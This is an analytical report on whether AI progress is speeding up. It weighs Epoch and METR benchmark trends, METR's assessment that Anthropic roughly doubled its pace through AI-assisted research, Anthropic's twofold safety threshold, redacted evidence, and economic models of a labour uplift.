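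Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, relative to a single straight line from 2023. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the three measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

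WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions companies have been training for. The index also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Epoch's forecasts for it start in January 2025, when o1 was already out, so they mostly test whether the pace changed again after that. I would not count the WeirdML result as strong evidence against an acceleration in 2024.

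Cross-validation hides later scores from the curve-fitting program, but it can't remove the researchers' hindsight. When Epoch's researchers included the reasoning split among the candidate curves in 2026, they already knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well. The split's success is therefore better evidence against a single straight line than for a break at exactly that moment. It also doesn't establish that reasoning itself was the cause. Epoch points out that within the same few months companies also began using more computation for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

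Epoch's most important caveat is that all three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and a program can check the answers, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. Progress could therefore speed up in coding and mathematics but change little elsewhere. Naam's figures from late 2026 suggest that the speed-up may not extend even to all technical work. Naam finds that the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

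### How the start date changes the answer

METR's doubling times depend more on the start date than on almost anything else. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods, with uncertainty intervals for some of them (METR, 2026).

| Data since | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks | Growth per year on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
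| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The new figure for 2019 still uses old results for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

The same page gives doubling times of 89 and 196 days, so people can quote it to argue either that AI is racing ahead or that it isn't. Neither figure is wrong, because the first averages over two years and the second over seven. But the 89-day figure, which covers the period since 2024, has no confidence interval and rests on the fewest models. It also leaves out a flat stretch in 2023. On the new tasks, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 had almost identical horizons of about three and a half minutes, so a trend that begins in 2023 includes most of a year in which OpenAI's best model barely improved.

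The three doubling times get shorter down the table. Progress may still be speeding up, but a single speed-up would give the same pattern because the periods overlap. Suppose task length doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then until the end of 2025. The average doubling time would be 5.4 months since 2019, 3.8 months since 2023 and 3 months since 2024. To find out whether the pace is still changing, an analyst has to compare periods that don't overlap, or add new models and see whether the doubling time changes.

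METR has since added models from early 2026. Poleg's *Old/New* gives the later fitted doubling times as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The second figure is almost the same as January's 131 days, so the newest models did not make the trend noticeably faster. However, METR had also corrected an error since January, and the correction lowered recent horizons, which would have hidden some of any acceleration.

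The new task set also made growth look faster, because it lowered the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Part of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days comes from the change in tasks.

### When more releases look like faster progress

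More frequent releases can make AI progress appear to speed up even when the underlying pace is unchanged. Between releases, the best public score stays flat while companies keep improving their unreleased models. Suppose those improvements add a steady 12 points a year. If a new model comes out once a year, the best public model is six months old on average and so six points behind. Switching to monthly releases would cut its average age to half a month and the gap to half a point, raising the average public score by 5.5 points. A chart of public scores would show an acceleration during the switch, then return to its old slope.

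Releases have become more frequent. The ECI data behind Epoch AI's September 2026 update show no new record for almost a year after GPT-4, whereas the records of 5 February, 5 March, 23 April and 9 June 2026 were four to seven weeks apart. The newsletter One Useful Thing counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4. That figure counts launches and changes of leader, and it would be just as high if each new model had been only slightly better than the last.

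More releases also mean more chances for a lucky score. Epoch's intervals for recent models imply a typical error of nearly two points. If ten equally good models came out with independent errors of that size, the top scorer would appear about three points better than it really was. A chart that shows only record-setters picks out these lucky scores, and picks out more of them as the number of models grows.

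To guard against these effects, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models. The second used every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record. The third carried the best score forward day by day, and the fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, which removes the flat stretches. The main conclusions held in all four versions, and the steeper slope has now lasted two years. Release frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though it may have contributed to the jump.

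### A jump, a new slope or a rising slope

"Progress has accelerated" can describe three patterns. After a one-off jump, the score is higher than the old trend predicted but grows at the old rate. If the slope rises once and stays there, the lead over the old trend widens by the same amount each year. If the slope keeps rising, each year's gain is bigger than the last. People who talk of runaway progress usually mean only the third pattern, and forecasts for a few years ahead depend heavily on which one is right.

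Epoch's ECI records allow a simple check. Dividing the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases gives a slope in points per year. The scores below come from the September data, except GPT-6 Astra's 167, which comes from Epoch's later page on that model.

| From | To | Gain | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024) | 3.8 | 1.27 years | 3.0 |
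| o1-preview (135.8, September 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026) | 31.2 | 1.97 years | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026) | 17.0 | 1.07 years | 15.8 |

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to all the record-setting models in each group and found that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and reasoning models gained 14, a little over twice as fast. The first two rows alone suggest that progress became five times faster.

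The difference comes from the choice of endpoints. GPT-4 was about three points above Epoch's line for its period and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about one point below, so the slope between them is much too shallow. If the first stretch ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 instead, its slope is 5.8 points a year, close to Epoch's figure. In the reasoning group, the endpoints make the slope too steep. o1-preview was about 1.5 points below the line and Astra about 1.7 above it, which adds 1.6 points a year to a two-year slope. o1-preview also didn't set a record, because o1-mini came out on the same day and scored higher.

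A slope calculated from two scores is also affected by the uncertainty in both. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the rate in the first row could be anything from zero to about 7 points a year. An error in one score has less effect on a line fitted to ten or more models, so claims about pace should use a fitted line wherever there are enough points.

The last row still helps distinguish a one-time change in slope from a slope that keeps rising. The rate was 15.8 points a year both from o1-preview to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Astra. Starting from o1-mini lowers the first figure to 14.8, and because Astra's score is rounded, the second could be anywhere from 15.4 to 16.3. Either way, there is no sign of a large increase within the reasoning period. Shorter periods are too noisy to help. The rate up to Astra is 14.5 points a year measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026,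 but 19.2 measured from Claude Fable 5 seven weeks later.

The public scores are therefore more consistent with a jump followed by a lasting change of slope. On the day o1-preview came out, Epoch's line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equalled about nine months of progress at the old rate, although the uncertainty on both lines is nearly as large as the gap. Since then, according to Epoch, the best score has risen linearly.

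Progress could still be speeding up too gradually to detect in these scores. If the rate had started at 14 points a year in September 2024 and grown by 2.8 points each year since, a straight line fitted across the two years would never be off by more than a point, while single scores are uncertain by about three. Yet after five years, the best model would be 35 points above where a constant 14 points a year would have put it. The data can rule out a sharp acceleration in these scores since 2024, but not one this gradual.

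### Was Claude Mythos Preview an outlier?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, it looked to some people like the start of another acceleration. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI on Substack, wrote that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because a single model hardly changes the best estimate of a trend.

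Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's index, roughly on trend, which seems to conflict with the AECI result. But the outside estimate is only a conversion of Anthropic's own figures, as a reader of Todd's essay pointed out. The results differ because the AECI result compares Mythos with earlier Claude models, while the other compares it with the best from any company. Epoch's data fit this explanation, since much of the apparent leap was Anthropic catching up with the industry. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when the line for the industry's best was at 157.1. Going from 155 to 161 is about five months of progress at 14 points a year, but the industry's line had reached 159.6 by early April, so Mythos was only about 1.4 points above it.

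Todd offered four possible explanations, which predict different results for later models. If Mythos was a fluke or a case of catching up, later models should have been close to the old trend line. The same is true if Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, since that brings future gains forward and can't continue at the same rate. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Rapid gains should have continued if models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, or if AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two explanations more plausible.

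He also listed what to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend, and those results are now available.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Epoch's line that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | early April | about 161 | 159.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
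| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |

The line was fitted partly to GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, so they should be near it. The last three models are a better test because they were not used in the fit. They fall on both sides of the line, well inside the band where Epoch expected 90% of new records to land. For twelve weeks after Fable 5, no model in Epoch's data beat it. On this evidence, Mythos did not begin a faster trend for the industry as a whole.

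Todd's favourite measure, the time horizon, couldn't show whether progress had sped up. He expected Mythos to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR can reliably measure. One Useful Thing, drawing on METR's data, gives 17 hours for the best model of April 2026. Two months of growth at a four-month doubling time would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the same figure, but the match is weak evidence because 17 hours is also above METR's limit.

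Even the starting point of that comparison depends on how the horizon is estimated. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. At the 89-day doubling time, the difference equals about two months of progress, which is the interval between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This favours the model, but it made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

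The strongest evidence against Mythos being a lone outlier comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that these models don't fit a single step at Mythos. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for the company includes them, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. The outlier explanation therefore looks weak for Anthropic, even though the industry's public scores stayed on their earlier trend.

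These results can both be right. A company that starts behind can speed up for some time without moving the industry's frontier, and models that nobody outside the company has tested don't appear in Epoch's data. If the internal gains are general and reach the public, the ECI should eventually rise above its trend line. For a record-setting model released at the beginning of December 2026, that line predicts a score of about 169, and only a score above 175 would exceed Epoch's 90% band.

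## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmark scores can show that a company's models are improving faster, but explaining why requires information from inside the company about how its researchers work and what they spend. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research.

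### What METR had access to

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and received data from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR also met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it believes know most about measuring the speed-up. The interviews left out some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

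METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, gives two of them. Research yields less as the easier ideas run out, and progress depends heavily on growth in compute, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the people who worked on METR's project supported the twofold figure, but some still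 disagreed.

### How large the speed-up is

METR's main measurement is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's simpler summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

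The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for uncertainty about METR's choice of models, dates and method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI growth of Anthropic's models since October 2025, relative to earlier growth, in METR's main analysis |
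| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's estimates under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with models from all developers included |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.63 | dprkay's estimate of the change in slope at Claude Mythos, with a separate one-off jump there |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish |

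None of these figures is below 1, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the evidence on how much is weak. A pace 1.1 times the old one would be a very small speedup. Even within METR's judgement of 1.3 to 3, a year could bring anything from less than four extra months of progress at the old pace to two extra years.

The AECI could overstate or understate Anthropic's progress. It consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress may have sped up on these tasks and much less on the messier work of real projects. METR also saw cases where AECI growth had understated growth in the models' practical effects, and signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. A single average since October 2025 would obscure such a rise.

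### Why the public frontier looks steadier

Epoch's public index shows the industry's best score rising in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no second bend a year later. Part of the explanation is that METR could count models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

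These models explain less of the gap than one might expect. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and that each pair is only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. According to Infobae, adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from models that Anthropic had already counted.

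The difference between one company and the whole field matters more. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist argued after METR's assessment came out that the 2024 bend in the industry's trend was really a bend in OpenAI's, because OpenAI's reasoning models pulled ahead and held the record for a while. Anthropic's trend didn't bend until late 2025. That speedup was also roughly twofold, and it is visible in Epoch's ordinary index without any internal data. Each company sped up once, at different times, so the industry's frontier is not moving at four times its original pace.

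When a company that trails the leader speeds up, the industry's best score can fail to show it for months. Suppose the best score rises 14 points a year, and a company five points behind speeds up from 14 points a year to 28. It gains on the leader at 14 points a year, so it catches up in a little over four months. Until then, the best score keeps rising at its old rate. After that, the company's releases should raise it at the new rate, unless the company withholds its best models.

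Whether this has happened can't yet be settled from Anthropic's public scores. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose from 155.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June, a rate of about 22 points a year. If the endpoint is instead Claude Opus 5, which came out in late July and scored 161.6, the rate is about 14 points a year, the same as the industry's. Both comparisons are defensible, since the first ends with a model that set a record and the second stays within the Opus line.

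METR itself raises the third possibility, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If the true earlier pace was a third faster than the AECI shows, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.4, the same figure METR found with all developers included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has two readings of that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic. nostalgebraist's account would also help explain the lower figure, because OpenAI's progress had already sped up by October 2025, which makes the earlier trend steeper.

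### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in Anthropic's speed. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would make Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before, and the other causes alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast. If the same 80% holds across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup, AI alone would make Anthropic between 1.2 and 2.6 times as fast.

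The case that AI caused the doubling rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious one. The interviews also fit AI being the cause. Interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Ruling out other explanations works only if the list of them is complete, and nostalgebraist suggests another that needs no extra growth in compute. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI and got the same boost a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. Since the pace of progress doubled once without coding agents, a second doubling is weak evidence that they caused it.

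METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores as roughly a straight line since the bend. If AI's contribution went from a minority to about 80% of the speed-up while the total pace stayed the same, the other causes must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, because a new training method tends to give its largest gains early, but it would be something of a coincidence. The evidence that persuaded METR is mostly in the pages that Anthropic removed.

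If a late boost from reinforcement learning explains the speedup, Anthropic should progress steadily at its new pace and eventually slow down. If the main cause is AI's contribution to research, the pace should rise again as each new model takes over more of the work, unless the problems get harder at the same rate. dprkay's explanation lies between the two, with a large jump at Mythos and then a moderately steeper slope from using it internally. METR's data count against a jump alone, but they fit quite well with a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep.

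### Which kinds of evidence deserve most weight

Trends in capability deserve the most weight because they measure what the claim is about, though they don't identify the cause. Controlled trials rank second because they can establish a cause. Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads ranks third, followed by counts of code and then staff's reports of their own productivity.

In 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled trial. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?", in Japanese) describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers, who had contributed for years to large open-source projects, listed real tasks from those projects. METR then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Most chose Cursor Pro, a coding tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

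Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not explain the gap and that time saved is only one part of productivity. The slowdown result is out of date because the models involved are several generations old, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant to any survey of AI users.

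METR (2026) reported in February that it had trouble updating the trial, partly because the way developers work had changed. Many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so losing them makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. If someone starts three agents on three tasks and answers email while they run, it isn't clear how many minutes belong to each task.

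METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. No controlled trial therefore gives a usable figure for current models. Even a perfect trial would measure how fast individuals finish assigned tasks, and a company can finish many more tasks without improving its models at the same rate.

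Anthropic's R&D Automation Index attempts to measure AI research and development work directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and how they rate who led a piece of work may change from one version to the next.

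The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't translate directly into speed. If 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time and now took none, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's leading role therefore can't explain a doubling on its own. Much of the remaining speedup would have to come from its help with the other 74% of the work, which fits what METR heard in its interviews. The share could also rise because Claude leads many small projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which would add to the index without saving anyone time.

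The share of code written by AI is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. An 80% share could mean that total output has grown fivefold, if people still write as much code as before, or that it hasn't grown at all, if they write only a fifth as much.

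The volume of code is a better guide. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

Suppose researchers split their time equally between coding and everything else, and every result needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding became instant, they could do only twice as much of everything else, and so could use only twice as much code, as one reader of Kwa's post pointed out. If they produce eight times as much code, then either they have found ways to substitute code for other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. In a standard model that allows substitution, if coding contributes half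 of the value, an eightfold gain in coding multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding contributes only a quarter, it multiplies output by about 1.7.

Another reader described the second possibility from experience. A team can test more product ideas because code takes little effort to write, but it finds good ones about as often as before. This team could have the same code count as one making discoveries eight times as fast.

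Self-reports are the weakest evidence, and they give the highest numbers. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from the company's pace.

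Even a true 12-fold gain in staff speed might only roughly double the company's pace. If half the time spent developing a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for computers to finish training runs and experiments, making the staff 12 times as fast makes development only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls establish that staff find each new model much more useful than the last, but not that it speeds up their work, since the developers in the 2025 trial also found AI useful while it was slowing them down.

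### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. Anthropic has described its position several times in 2026.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought that the report's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could do all of the research. It noted that the report also relied heavily on material that the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this material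 with METR during other joint work.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall figure above 2 seemed "plausible." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought that describing it as about two would have been more informative than describing it as below two.

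The public sentence was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed because it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any such figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

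In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That minimum is compatible with the earlier "just below 2", so it isn't necessarily a retreat. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave about 1.7, and METR gave 1.9 in November. The August statement is about how much AI speeds up research, while the Haiku card's figure and METR's are about how fast benchmark scores rise from all causes. On METR's central figures, AI's own contribution would be about 1.7 times, so "about twice as fast" and "AI has not yet doubled the pace" could both be true.

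The choice of baseline can decide whether Anthropic has crossed the line in its policy, because METR's estimate of 1.9 is so close to 2. METR compares against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The relevant multiple is below 1.9 if Anthropic had a faster stretch earlier, but it may be higher if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, since the true pre-AI pace may then have been slower. Cotra thinks the threshold has been crossed, and the policy's wording supports her view because AI need only be a plausible cause.

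ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He said that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to specify which earlier period it treats as having the fastest sustained rate of progress, and how much of the increase since then it attributes to AI.

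### Evidence the public cannot check

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement in this assessment far more than would be ideal, given what is at stake. This is because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic says the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off, though the company is still assessing the pros and cons.

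That argument is convincing for the details of training methods but less so for evidence about the size of the speed-up, since a better estimate of AI's share would teach a rival little about how to go faster. Some of that evidence may be impossible to separate from the training details, and METR notes that even describing certain redactions would reveal sensitive information. Still, Naam observes that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, which includes how often OpenAI's agents succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI evidently thought it could publish those figures without helping its competitors too much.

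Anthropic's incentives conflict. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and investors may like a story of rapid progress, but its safety threshold at 2 gave it a reason to report a lower number. METR complained that the August report understated the acceleration, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole story as marketing. METR could disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These protections would let readers see if a conclusion rested on hidden evidence, but not whether METR had interpreted that evidence correctly.

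A second evaluator with access to the full 100 pages could look for such mistakes without making anything public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish points to Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, a plan separate from METR's assessment.

Outsiders can already check some of the evidence by redrawing METR's AECI chart, as dprkay did, and by comparing the public models' positions on it with their scores on Epoch's index. Once Anthropic releases models as strong as Model 4, Epoch can score them on its own index and see whether they lie above the old trend. The 80% attributed to AI cannot be tested this way, because no benchmark score will show how fast Anthropic would have moved without Claude.

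## Working out whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company whose pace has doubled may stay at the new pace, speed up again or fall back. For the speed-up to sustain itself, progress has to keep getting faster even if nobody adds more staff or computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled doesn't establish that the speed-up is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before.

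Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a model in which one parameter sets how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and another sets whether the pace then rises or falls as the improved AI works on the next version. Progress could therefore speed up further or slow down after a large initial jump.

### From a doubled pace to a labour uplift

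Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company can train an equally good model with a third of the computation, or a better one with the same amount. Finding better algorithms takes research labour, from people and increasingly from AI agents, and computation for experiments.

Cotra uses this to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate in one year.

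Labour has to speed up by even more, because experiments still need computers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly stand in for each other, which economists write as

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^λ × E^(1−λ), with λ = 1/2.

L is research labour, E is experiment compute and λ (lambda) sets how much labour matters. With E unchanged, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. More generally, if algorithms used to supply a share s of progress and AI makes the total m times as fast, the labour uplift has to be

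(1 + (m − 1)/s)^(1/λ).

For a doubling, the answer varies widely with the two assumptions.

| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Uplift if λ = 2/3 | Uplift if λ = 1/2 | Uplift if λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| One half | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 6.3 | 16 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold. Those figures put the algorithms' share between about 42% and 60%, and the required uplift between 7 and 11 if λ is one half. The exponent λ matters much more than the share and is harder to measure. A company that spends its money efficiently should have a λ close to labour's share of its research costs, and the paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. A λ of one third would raise the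 required uplift to 27, more than twice what even Anthropic's staff claimed in their Slack polls.

The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Under Cotra's two assumptions of one half, that requires an uplift of about six, while METR's full range gives an uplift of about two to eighteen. Cotra allows for part of this range by saying that algorithms may be improving two to three times as fast, which gives an uplift of four to nine.

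Cotra then raises her estimate for today to about ten and notes that it is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of twelve. The match is weak evidence, because the range is so wide and the polls are so informal. A tenfold uplift would also be stranger than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside.

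### Why holding the new pace takes more and more effort

Cotra raised her estimate because of diminishing returns. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. For some years, hiring and new computers made up for this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that in those years research effort (labour and experiment compute combined) and algorithmic efficiency both tripled annually, so the same percentage gain took three times as much effort as the year before.

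A faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner. If algorithms go from improving threefold a year to improving 27-fold, research effort must also grow 27-fold a year to maintain that pace. If human staff and experiment compute each keep tripling every year, and labour still has an exponent of one half, the uplift from AI would have to rise another 81-fold in the first year, on top of the ninefold jump that started the speed-up.

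On these assumptions, Cotra's figure of ten fits only the lower end of her range. If algorithms are improving twice as fast as before, the required uplift starts at four and reaches ten after about five months. If they are improving three times as fast, it starts at nine and passes ten in less than two weeks. Either AI has driven most of the doubled pace for only a short time, which is roughly what METR thinks, or diminishing returns are milder than estimated here.

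### The condition for self-sustaining growth

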